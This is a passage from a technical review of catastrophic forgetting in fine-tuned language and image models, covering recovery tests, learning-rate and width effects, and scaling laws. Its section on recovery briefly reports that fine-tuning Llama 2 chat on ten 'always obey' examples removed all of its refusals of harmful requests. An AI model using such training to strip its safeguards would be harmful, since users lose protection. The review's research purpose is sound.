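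The last row is the most relevant to the dispute. It covers s1.1, a set of models that academic researchers trained from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 on about a thousand worked solutions. Riemer and colleagues started from the same instruction-tuned models and also used a thousand examples, but found that the 14B model lost more than the 7B model. In s1.1, the 14B model lost less. The 7B and 14B s1.1 models also newly passed 9.1% and 7.2% of questions, so their average scores rose. Long solutions to hard problems are much closer to the benchmark questions than headlines or simplified passages are, and Harmon and colleagues asked every model to reason step by step before answering. A small dataset alone doesn't make larger models forget more.

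Training on narrow data caused more new failures. Of two models built for reasoning about code, the 7B model newly failed 17.7% of questions and the 14B model 14.9%, so the larger model again did better.

Harmon and colleagues group benchmarks that show similar trends, and their Knowledge/QA category is an exception to the pattern, with losses after instruction tuning of 6.8% at 3B, 15.0% at 7B, 23.4% at 14B and 15.3% at 32B. These losses are poor evidence that larger models lose more knowledge, because the category's name is misleading. It combines two small parts of MMLU with questions about children's stories and a test of counting objects. Most of MMLU's subjects are in the liberal-arts and science categories, where losses fell with model size, from 8.7% to 5.3% and from 6.5% to 4.4% respectively.

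Counting questions one at a time doesn't show why the model got them wrong. Harmon and colleagues note that their measure could register a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has. For example, their code models showed modest forgetting when the prompt included a few solved questions. With a plain chat prompt and no examples, the forgetting looked large, mostly because the models had started writing code in their replies. Asked who was president of the United States, such a model might reply and then add a program, which sometimes contained the answer. Some of the code-reasoning models also answered with a number when the test wanted a letter. An automatic marker counts these replies as errors even if the model knows the answer.

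### Knowledge a model still has but doesn't use

Researchers test whether a model has lost knowledge or only stopped using it by training it a little more on data that doesn't contain the test answers. If its score recovers, the model must still have had the knowledge.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran the cleanest version of this test. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and an employer's city, so that they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They then trained a new model in three stages:

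1. Pretraining on plain statements about 100,000 of the people.
2. Task 0, in which the model learned to answer questions about those same people. It needed no new facts for this, only the habit of answering in the right form.
3. Task 1, in which the model learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never met. This required new facts as well.

Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of Task 1. That seems too few steps to erase the details of 100,000 people, and the recovery test confirms that they didn't. At various points, Zheng and colleagues copied the model, retrained the copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. Retraining on one half couldn't teach a copy the facts in the other half. The copies scored almost 100% through those first 150 steps and still scored 96% at the end of Task 1. At most about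 4% of the drop in accuracy came from lost knowledge, and the paper calls the rest spurious forgetting.

Their explanation is that the model learned Task 0 by adjusting how it turns a question into a lookup of stored facts, and that the first steps of Task 1 undid this adjustment. They measured the angles between weight changes at different stages and found that the early steps of Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same directions as Task 0 had. Later steps, which stored the new facts, changed them in quite different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which process the input first. Freezing those layers during Task 1 raised final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

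Safety scores can also recover quickly after they fall. Zheng and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on ten examples that recast it as an assistant that always obeys. Its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the rate returned to about 99%. Ung and colleagues also nearly restored their models' original scores with a few training steps on the safety data. Recovery this quick means the earlier safety training still has an effect in the weights. Until the model is retrained, though, it is as dangerous to users as one that has lost the ability to refuse.

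The recovery tests in that paper don't compare model sizes on the same task. Its theoretical part does contain something relevant. For a simplified network, Zheng and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far new training can shift the final output, and the limit grows in proportion to

L (1 + δ)^(L−1)

where L is the number of layers and δ is a small constant. Larger models usually have more layers, so this might seem to predict a size effect. But an upper limit says how large the shift could be, and the actual shift may be much smaller. Qwen 2.5 also offers a rough check, because its 7B model has 28 layers and its 3B model has 36. If depth were what mattered, the 3B model should have forgotten more in Riemer and colleagues' experiment, and it forgot less, 14.4 points against 17.1.

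Jiang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by studying function vectors, which are compact patterns of activity inside a model that represent the task it is carrying out, such as translating a word or picking an option. They attribute most forgetting to a bias in which function the model activates after training, and find that training overwrites little of the functions themselves. They also built a training method that holds the function vector steady, and it reduced forgetting on four benchmarks.

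Other researchers had argued this earlier. Harmon and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan as showing that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task it faces but leaves its abilities intact.

### Does recovery depend on size?

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Riemer and colleagues ran recovery tests, so their results don't show whether the models' knowledge was erased or just unused. Both groups did reduce forgetting by mixing other data into the training. When Luo and colleagues added 10,000 of Alpaca's general instruction examples to the five writing tasks, LLaMA's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 30%, compared with 26.8% without them. Riemer and colleagues reduced forgetting by adding web text. But both groups included the extra data throughout training, not after scores had fallen, so the data may have prevented knowledge from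 being overwritten rather than helped the models recover it.

There are hints that some of the damage was to how the models answer. Luo and colleagues put five solved questions before each MMLU question, which should have reminded the models what a good answer looks like, yet the scores still fell to chance. This is evidence against a simple failure to recognise the format, but it doesn't rule out a deeper change, of the kind Zheng and colleagues describe, in how the model gets from a question to a stored fact.

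*Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, is the only size comparison here that includes a recovery test. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the Alpaca instruction data for ten passes, saving a copy after each. They then "restored" each copy by training it for one pass on about 40,000 passages of ordinary web text, which had as many tokens in total as one pass of the instruction data. To avoid teaching the model anything new, they picked passages that the original model could already predict easily. They compared the original, fine-tuned and restored models on MMLU and ARC, a set of science questions.

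To check that the restoring step worked, they measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, on another 10,000 passages of plain web text. Instruction tuning steadily raised perplexity, but the restoring step brought it back to the original level even after ten passes.

In the 7B model, most of the fine-tuned copies scored below the original, but the restored copies from the first few passes matched or beat it. Zhang and colleagues call this reversible drop pseudo forgetting. After about four passes, restoring no longer brought the scores back fully, which they call actual forgetting. The 13B model reached that point after two passes. They conclude that larger models are more likely to lose knowledge for good during instruction tuning.

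This is the best evidence on the question, since the test separates lost habits from lost knowledge and the models started far above the chance level, at more than 40% and 50% on MMLU. Several things weaken it:

- It compares only two models, on one instruction dataset, with the same learning rate for both. The 13B model might simply have fitted the data in fewer passes.
- The scores appear only in graphs, and the differences are small. For the 7B model, everything plotted on MMLU lies between roughly 41% and 47%.
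- The result concerns when full recovery stops. It doesn't show that the 13B model ended up losing more than the 7B model did.
- Failure to recover after one pass of web text may mean that the model needed a different kind of retraining. Zheng and colleagues used questions in the original format, which is a more direct way to bring back a lost habit of answering.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that actual forgetting begins when a model becomes overconfident and starts to memorise the instruction data. They found that the 7B model memorised more of the data with every pass, and that the examples were still memorised after the restoring step. If larger models memorise instruction data faster, that would explain why the 13B model reached the turning point sooner, but they measured memorisation only in the 7B model.

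## Could the training settings, rather than size, cause the difference?

Training settings could cause much of the difference, but neither Luo and colleagues nor Riemer and colleagues designed their experiments to test this. Riemer and colleagues chose their learning rate and LoRA rank in preliminary runs on the 3B model and then used them at every size. In another study, changing only the learning rate and batch size of a 7B model shifted its forgetting by more than nine points, with almost no effect on what it learned. That is nearly as large as the 11.6-point gap in forgetting between the 1.5B and 14B models. For settings to explain the gap, there would still have to be a reason why the same settings make a larger model forget more.

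### Why one learning rate may be too high for a wider model

Larger language models usually have more layers, and each layer is also wider, meaning that it handles more numbers per token. One output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where d is the width. Riemer and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, whether its gradient is large or small.

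Suppose an update needs to raise y. Adam raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers the weights on negative ones, so all d changes push y in the same direction. The total change is about

Δy ≈ η (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_d|) = η d x̄

where x̄ is the average size of an input. If x̄ stays the same as the network gets wider, doubling the width doubles the change in the output. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, gives a rule that corrects for this in networks trained from scratch: divide Adam's learning rate for such layers by the width.

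The next table applies the rule to the widths in the Qwen 2.5 model files, using the 3B model as the reference because Riemer and colleagues tuned on it.

| Qwen 2.5 size | Width | Output change per update at a fixed learning rate (1.5B = 1) | Learning rate that would equalise the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 1.0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3B | 2,048 | 1.3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7B | 3,584 | 2.3 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
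| 14B | 5,120 | 3.3 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

By this estimate, the learning rate of 10⁻⁴ was about two and a half times too high for the 14B model and slightly too low for the 1.5B model. That would make forgetting increase with model size, as Riemer and colleagues found.

None of the size studies tested this hypothesis, and the estimate is rough. It assumes the extreme case, in which all the weight changes reinforce one another on a given input. LoRA also weakens the argument, because only one of its two matrices, θ_A, takes the full-width input. The other, θ_B, takes 32 numbers at every model size. Since θ_B starts at zero, the first update doesn't change θ_A, and the effect of width can only build up afterwards.

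Luo and colleagues also used one learning rate throughout, and their 7.1B BLOOMZ model is 2.7 times as wide as the 1.1B one. But the size effect in BLOOMZ mostly disappears after a correction for guessing, so there is less of a difference to explain.

The same experiments give one sign that the LoRA settings were too aggressive. A weak KL penalty cut the 14B model's forgetting by more than 40% without reducing its gain on new tasks, so much of the forgetting under plain training was unnecessary for that gain.

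### Similar gains, very different forgetting

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, by Joshi, Srebro and Malach, is the most thorough study of training settings. They fully fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on tool use for two passes, once with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, and once with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16. They tested both versions on the same six benchmarks as Riemer and colleagues and averaged the results over three seeds.

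| | Before training | Higher learning rate and batch size | Lower learning rate and batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (new task) | 41.2 | 67.4 | 66.3 |
| IFEval | 73.3 | 40.1 | 69.9 |
| HumanEval | 64.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 | 36.1 | 45.7 |
| HellaSwag | 62.0 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| WinoGrande | 71.0 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| Average of the six benchmarks | 65.0 | 54.3 | 63.5 |

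With the gentler settings, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on general capabilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question.

Under the aggressive settings, more than three quarters of the points lost were on IFEval and HumanEval, which test instruction following and coding. MMLU, the broadest knowledge test, fell by 1.3 points. Across Joshi, Srebro and Malach's three new tasks, the highest learning rate they tried reduced scores by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form answers and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. This makes it more likely that Riemer and colleagues' models also lost mostly the habit of answering in the right form, although the training data differed and Joshi, Srebro and Malach leave LoRA to future work.

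The effect also appeared when training on two tasks in sequence. Training on chemistry and then on tool use at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ made the model forget much of its chemistry and damaged its general capabilities, though the run would have looked successful from its final tool-use score of 64.3% alone. Lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size to 16 for only the second task was enough to keep the chemistry. A run with the bar exam as a third task also avoided severe forgetting.

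They had trouble reproducing forgetting as severe as some earlier work had reported, and could not find the reason.

### How to choose the settings

Developers often choose the settings that score best on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach propose two rules that also count retention. One maximises the sum

U = Δ_L + Δ_R

where Δ_L is the gain on the new task in points and Δ_R is the change in the average score on the old tests, which is negative if the model forgets. The other sets a limit, such as a two-point loss, and picks the settings with the largest new-task gain within it.

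They tried 21 combinations of settings for the 7B model, with seven learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. They measured retention with nine tests, including the two safety tests. On chemistry, choosing settings by new-task score alone gained 2.2 more points than choosing by the sum, but lost 7.1 more points of old capabilities. On tool use, both methods led to the same settings.

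Gentler settings did not remove the trade-off between learning and forgetting on every task. On the bar exam, the settings with the best net result gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. When forgetting was limited to two points, the largest available gain was 7.3. Tuning the settings on this task could therefore reduce forgetting only by giving up some learning.

Batch size mattered less than the learning rate. Below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, models trained with a batch size of 16 generally learned at least as much as those trained with larger batches, without forgetting more. This makes it less likely that the smaller batches Luo and colleagues used for their smallest models distorted their size comparison, though they used different models and tasks.

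During training on the new task, neither the loss nor several measures of how far the weights had moved differed noticeably between the runs that forgot badly and those that didn't. If the width hypothesis is right, the total distance the weights move would be a poor guide to forgetting, because the same movement could change the output more in a wider model.

### What the 14B runs show about size

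They repeated the sweep on the 14B model without the lowest learning rate and again found settings with similar gains but very different forgetting. The table gives results for the settings with the highest sum of gain and retention.

| | 7B: gain | 7B: points forgotten | 7B: learning rate | 14B: gain | 14B: points forgotten | 14B: learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26.5 | 1.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
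| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 19.9 | 5.3 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

After tuning, the 14B model forgot no more than the 7B model on any task, so larger models don't always forget more. But the 14B model scored higher before tuning on all three tasks and gained less, so part of its better retention may come from having less to learn. Two model sizes, one twice as large as the other, are also too few to establish a trend.

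The 14B model is 1.43 times as wide as the 7B model, so if the width hypothesis is right, its best learning rate should be about 30% lower. The selected rate was 20% lower for the bar exam and the same for the other two tasks. This counts slightly against the hypothesis, although the grid of learning rates had only a few values and the two models used different versions of the optimiser.

The paper's Llama runs fit the hypothesis better. Llama 3.1 8B is twice as wide as Llama 3.2 1B, and the aggressive settings, which come from another group's training scripts, used half the learning rate for it (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 10⁻⁴). After training on general-knowledge questions, the 8B model lost 59% of its average score on the other tests and the 1B model lost 55%. After training on instruction following, they lost 44% and 45%. The 8B model lost more points both times, but with the learning rate adjusted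 for width, the relative drops were about equal. The evidence is weak, because this is one pair of models from different releases and the adjustment was a coincidence.

### Kalajdzievski's scaling law

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024), an earlier attempt to explain forgetting by training settings, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The study trained the 7B chat version of Llama 2 with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256, on either instruction data or 100 recent news articles.

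Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text. Changes in accuracy can greatly understate how far a model has drifted from the original. In one test, accuracy on science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions.

Forgetting turned out to be close to a straight-line function of the fine-tuning loss L_ft. For the instruction data the fit was

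forgetting ≈ 2.05 − 1.73 L_ft

so each fall of 0.1 in the fine-tuning loss came with a rise of about 0.17 in forgetting. The line explained 94.5% of the variation for the instruction data and 97.4% for the news articles. A second formula predicts forgetting from the number of trained parameters P and the number of update steps N:

forgetting ≈ 0.99 − 0.0035 [(388,000 / P)^0.035 + (23.6 / N)^0.147]^7.69

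At 260 steps, increasing the rank from 8 (about 20 million trained parameters) to 256 (about 640 million) raises the result from about 0.87 to 0.92. At rank 8, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 260 raises it from about 0.80 to 0.87. Training for 2.6 times as long therefore did more harm than training 32 times as many parameters. Even the rank 8 models, which forgot least, became less safe. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, the one trained on news refused 24, and the one trained on instructions refused 16.

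Kalajdzievski concluded that stopping early or training fewer parameters cannot avoid forgetting at a given level of fine-tuning performance. Kalajdzievski also concluded that larger models forget more mainly because they reach a lower fine-tuning loss, but the experiments can't support this claim because they used a single 7B model. The claim also conflicts with Luo and colleagues' results, in which the 7.1B BLOOMZ model forgot more than the 3B model but learned less.

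In the paper's appendix, Kalajdzievski tried the straight-line law on other training methods, including one that trained only the top three layers. The law explained only 18.5% of the variation, and some methods caused more forgetting than their loss predicted. The formula with P and N explained 87%.

Kalajdzievski's main experiments did not vary the learning rate, but later work did. Marek and colleagues trained networks of six million parameters to the same loss on English and then to the same loss on Spanish. The networks fine-tuned at a higher learning rate lost more English, so forgetting did not depend only on the fine-tuning loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) also reports that large and small steps lead to qualitatively different models at the same fine-tuning loss. The line is therefore best read as describing one training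 recipe.

In Marek and colleagues' runs, halving an already low learning rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same loss and did not improve retention any further.

### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

Width might matter for a more general theoretical reason. A neural network can learn a new task in two ways. In the lazy regime, its internal activity for any given input barely changes, and many tiny adjustments add up to change the output. In the feature-learning or "rich" regime, the activity changes, so the network represents its inputs differently. Feature learning is more likely to cause forgetting because old tasks rely on the old representations.

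Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, tested this on small image classifiers that learned groups of image classes in sequence. They widened the networks under two sets of scaling rules. Under the first, wider networks became lazier, meaning that their features changed less during training, and they forgot less. Under the second, the maximal update parametrisation, feature learning stayed constant as width grew, and wider networks forgot about as much as narrow ones.

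They also varied the amount of feature learning directly, using a setting called γ₀ that runs from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). Forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and then rose steeply. Wider networks forgot less only below the threshold. The best compromise between learning and retention was at γ₀ ≈ 0.1 for every width they tried, so a developer could find the best value on a small network and reuse it on a large one. The threshold was higher when the tasks were more similar.

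Greater width did not make any of these networks forget more. However, Graldi and colleagues trained them with stochastic gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Under Adam with a fixed learning rate, the estimate above suggests that each update would change a wider network's internal activity more, pushing it towards feature learning and more forgetting. This combination of the two arguments is plausible but untested.

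Depth could add to the effect. Graldi and colleagues cite proofs that extra layers increase feature learning under both of their scaling rules. In preliminary experiments where they corrected the rules for depth, extra layers did not affect forgetting. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers and the 7B model has 28, so the extra layers may also have made the 14B model change more.

It isn't clear how well lazy theory describes language models. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, fine-tuned language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA and tracked individual facts. They built a linear approximation of how small weight changes affect a model's preference for the correct answer. Its predictions for small changes correlated with the real effects at 0.974 or higher, but five predictions about which facts the models would forget failed on new data.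 In the 0.6B model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the approximation. Under Adam, the linear relationship broke down after about ten steps, while Riemer and colleagues' runs took 125 steps. Forgetting in language models therefore seems to happen mostly outside the range where lazy theory works well.

### Does long pretraining make models fragile?

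A model's pretraining also affects how it responds to fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. More pretraining always improved the base model. After instruction tuning, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one at 2.3 trillion and about as well as the one at 1.5 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

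Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. In small networks trained from scratch, adding random noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer the network had been pretrained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage after longer pretraining, and at higher learning rates the damage began to outweigh the benefit of extra pretraining after less pretraining. For each OLMo-1B checkpoint, they chose the learning rate by its score on the new task alone. Joshi, Srebro and Malach found that choosing this way could cause needless forgetting. The effect might have been smaller if the choice had also taken retention into account.

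Within one family, this mechanism predicts that smaller models will forget more, because they usually see more tokens per parameter. The spare-capacity argument makes the same prediction, but Riemer and colleagues found the opposite. OLMo-1B became fragile beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, while OLMo-7B showed no such effect at 3 trillion, or about 430 per parameter. If fragility depends on this ratio, the 7B model would need around 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Springer and colleagues leave open whether it would become fragile with more pretraining.

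Pretraining settings could still have the opposite effect. Marek and colleagues found that networks pretrained at a high learning rate forgot less later, even when all networks started fine-tuning from the same loss. Rofin and colleagues report that lowering the learning rate during pretraining leaves the model at a sharper point, where small weight changes raise the loss more, and that this worsens later forgetting. If a developer pretrained its larger models at lower learning rates, as the width rule recommends, those models might forget more for that reason. Outsiders often can't see how pretraining settings differ between the sizes in a model family.

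### An experiment that would separate size from settings

A small extension of Riemer and colleagues' experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would keep the same five tasks, 1,000 examples per task and LoRA rank, but train every model at several learning rates, such as seven values between 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. They would then plot forgetting against new-task gain for each model size and compare the sizes at equal gain.

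If the curves coincide and the larger models lie further along them at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the settings caused the size effect. If the 14B model forgets more than the smaller ones at every level of gain, learning rate can't fully explain the difference. The gains in the original experiment were only two to three points on a measure that started at 81, so the researchers would also need a more sensitive measure, such as the loss on unseen examples of the new task.

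Adding the 32B model would test the width hypothesis, because it has the same width as the 14B model (5,120) but 64 layers instead of 48. If width makes a fixed learning rate too high, the two models should need about the same learning rate and forget similar amounts at 10⁻⁴. If depth matters, the 32B model should forget more. Further runs could use the width-adjusted learning rates in the table above, which should flatten the trend across the four smaller models if the hypothesis is right.

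This would take fewer training runs than the original study. Five sizes, seven learning rates, five tasks and three seeds make 525 short runs, while Riemer and colleagues' 16 combinations of replay and KL penalty, at four sizes with seven seeds per task, come to 2,240. The size check in *RL's Razor* already followed this design, but with chemistry questions rather than the short writing tasks on which larger models forgot more.

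## Why do image classifiers seem to show the opposite?

Image classifiers seem to show the opposite mainly because of one well-known study, *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, in which larger pretrained models forgot less. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) tried several learning rates for every model, used tasks that mostly resembled the pretraining images, and mainly measured forgetting of an earlier fine-tuned task. These choices explain only part of the conflict with the language-model results, because the larger image models also kept a larger share of what they had learned in pretraining. Other image studies found no benefit from size, and in one the models pretrained on the most data lost the most.

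### Two halves of CIFAR-10

Ramasesh and colleagues used five ResNets and three Vision Transformers. A ResNet passes small filters over an image, layer after layer. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes tokens. The ResNets had 14.0 to 62.6 million parameters and the Vision Transformers 5.7 to 86.7 million, so even the largest was less than a tenth the size of Luo and colleagues' smallest BLOOMZ model.

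Every model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images labelled with some 26,000 categories. The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Task A was to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and Task B was to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task took 500 updates of 512 images, or about ten passes through its 25,000 training images. Each task had its own output layer, so training on Task B changed the shared network but not the layer that turned the network's features into Task A answers.

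They trained each Vision Transformer on Task B at four learning rates and each ResNet at six, recording accuracy on both tasks throughout training. They then plotted what they call the forgetting frontier, the best Task B accuracy reached at each level of Task A accuracy. The frontier improved with size in both kinds of network. The smallest Vision Transformer lost about 6.5% of its Task A accuracy while learning Task B, and the largest lost less than 0.5%. In earlier work on the same kind of split, an 18-layer ResNet lost close to 40% with nothing done to prevent forgetting and 5% with replay.

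The pattern also held on ten CIFAR-100 tasks in a row, where the largest Vision Transformer lost an average of 1.8% per task. Ramasesh and colleagues ran two-task tests on pets, flowers, birds, cars, clip art and house numbers as well. In each, the average error on the two tasks fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents from −0.31 to −0.99 for Vision Transformers and from −0.47 to −1.53 for ResNets. At an exponent of −0.4, doubling the parameters cuts the error by about a quarter.

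This average error also depends on how well a model first learned Task A. On CIFAR-10, the smallest Vision Transformer reached 95.3% accuracy on Task A and the largest reached 99.4%, so the largest made far fewer errors before any forgetting.

To separate learning from forgetting, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training the pretrained ResNets early on Task A, so that they did no better on it than ResNets of the same size trained from scratch. The pretrained models still forgot much less, and the larger ones still forgot less than the smaller ones. Size hardly affected the frontier for models trained from scratch, so in these experiments it helped only after pretraining.

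Their tentative explanation is that pretrained models represent different classes in more separate ways. They measured the overlap between two classes as

S = Tr(Σ_AB Σ_ABᵀ) / √(Tr(Σ_AA Σ_AAᵀ) · Tr(Σ_BB Σ_BBᵀ))

where Σ_AB is the matrix of inner products between the network's features for images of class A and images of class B. An overlap near zero means that the two sets of features are almost unrelated, so a change made for one class should disturb the other less. The average overlap between Task A and Task B classes was 0.907 in a 101-layer ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in the pretrained version. It fell with size in the pretrained models and showed no clear trend in the others. This is a correlation, and Ramasesh and colleagues call it a partial explanation.

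*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* summarises another proposal, from a 2023 study by Mehta and colleagues, that pretrained models forget less because their weights lie in flatter regions of the loss, where a given change to them raises the loss less. However, Springer and colleagues found that very long pretraining made small language models more fragile. Ramasesh and colleagues found no such reversal, and the trade-off between old-task and new-task performance kept improving as pretraining went on.

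### What the models forgot from pretraining

An image classifier's closest equivalent to general capabilities is its accuracy on the pretraining categories. In an appendix, Ramasesh and colleagues report this accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on photographs of house numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the shares lost are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Before | After CIFAR-10 | Share lost | After house numbers | Share lost |
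|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 14.0M | 37.9 | 12.3 | 67% | 0.0 | 100% |
| ResNet, 23.5M | 40.8 | 14.3 | 65% | 0.1 | 100% |
| ResNet, 42.5M | 43.2 | 16.8 | 61% | 0.2 | 100% |
| ResNet, 58.1M | 44.5 | 19.4 | 56% | 0.2 | 100% |
| ResNet, 62.6M | 44.6 | 20.8 | 53% | 0.3 | 99% |
| Vision Transformer, 5.7M | 27.2 | 18.6 | 32% | 0.9 | 97% |
| Vision Transformer, 19.6M | 37.0 | 32.2 | 13% | 7.8 | 79% |
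| Vision Transformer, 86.7M | 47.7 | 43.0 | 10% | 30.2 | 37% |

Pretraining accuracy fell much more than accuracy on Task A. Even the largest Vision Transformer lost 4.7 points of it after training on CIFAR-10. These figures don't support the impression, which the headline result alone would give, that a large model's general abilities survive fine-tuning almost intact.

But the larger models did keep a larger share, which is the opposite of what Riemer and colleagues found in Qwen 2.5. Guessing can't explain the larger share, since a random guess among 26,000 categories is almost always wrong.

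The ResNets trained on house numbers behaved like the BLOOMZ models on knowledge questions. All of them fell to nearly zero, so the ones that started highest lost the most points. By absolute drop, the larger ResNets also forgot more, with the largest losing 44.3 points and the smallest 37.9.

### The language models in the same paper

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models, which had 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and were pretrained on web text. They trained each model on IMDb film reviews for 1,500 updates and then on English Wikipedia for 10,000, and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly. The best joint accuracy on the two kinds of text improved with model size.

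The two results look contradictory because this range of sizes covers all of Luo and colleagues' BLOOMZ models. But larger language models predict almost any text better, so a joint score would improve with size even if every model forgot the same amount. The new training also consisted of predicting ordinary text, as in pretraining, and the test included no exam questions or instructions. The experiment is therefore closer to the continual pretraining studies, in which larger models also tended to forget less, than to instruction tuning.

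### Image studies that found no benefit from size

Before the language-model experiments, researchers disagreed about whether larger image models forget less. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reported that width has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting. According to Graldi and colleagues, width helped even in networks trained from scratch, while extra depth didn't. A 2023 study by Wenger and others found that the benefit of width disappeared with longer training. Graldi and colleagues revisited that experiment and found that longer training at a reasonably high learning rate had moved the networks out of the lazy regime, in which features barely change.

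Two other comparisons found little difference. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), ResNets with 18 to 101 layers forgot individual memorised images at similar rates, except that the largest forgot hard ones more slowly. *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision* (2022) found no significant difference between image models with 12 and 24 layers.

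Lee (2024), in *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning*, trained four ResNets from scratch on CIFAR-10, divided into five tasks of two classes. In this online setting, the images arrived as a stream, and the model could revisit only those held in a 500-image replay memory. Average accuracy over the course of training fell as the networks got larger, from 66.5% in a slimmed-down 18-layer network to 61.1% in the standard 18-layer version, 57.6% with 34 layers and 45.9% with 50.

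Forgetting did not follow that order. The 50-layer network forgot most in the online setting and least in ordinary offline training. Lee's result therefore seems to reflect differences in learning more than in forgetting. A big network with random weights probably can't learn much from a few passes through a small dataset. The result agrees with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that size doesn't help without pretraining, but it provides little evidence about pretrained models.

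Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, present evidence that is harder to reconcile with the view that scale protects against forgetting. They used eight sets of images that show familiar categories in unusual forms, such as sketches, cartoons, corrupted photographs and odd viewpoints. They fine-tuned each model on one set, tested it on the other seven, and averaged the change in accuracy over all eight choices of fine-tuning set.

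A Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a smaller labelled set, gained 1.3 points. The same architecture lost 38.1 points when its pretraining had begun with LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images with captions from the web. That model had learned by CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with their captions. CLIP models of a fixed size lost more as their pretraining data grew:

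| Pretraining images | Average change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 100 million | −7.3 points |
| 400 million | −23.8 points |
| 2 billion | −33.0 points |

In a slightly different CLIP architecture, the model pretrained on two billion images fell from 53.5% to 16.1%, while the one pretrained on 400 million fell from 50.2% to 19.0%. The initially stronger model finished lower, as the 14B Qwen model did against the 7B one in Riemer and colleagues' experiment.

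In the current version of the paper, the supervised models, which learned from labelled images only, didn't show the collapse. Gentler training also made it less severe. Switching the optimiser from stochastic gradient descent to AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ reduced the LAION-2B model's loss from 38.1 points to 4.8, although the models trained on the two web-scale datasets were still the least robust.

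The amount of pretraining data and the number of parameters are also different variables. Hwang and colleagues' results include a few comparisons between models of different sizes with the same pretraining. Among Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the same augmentation recipe, the small model lost 2.3 points, the medium one 5.5 and the large one 2.1. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers both lost 5.2 points. These comparisons show no trend with size.

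### How the designs differ

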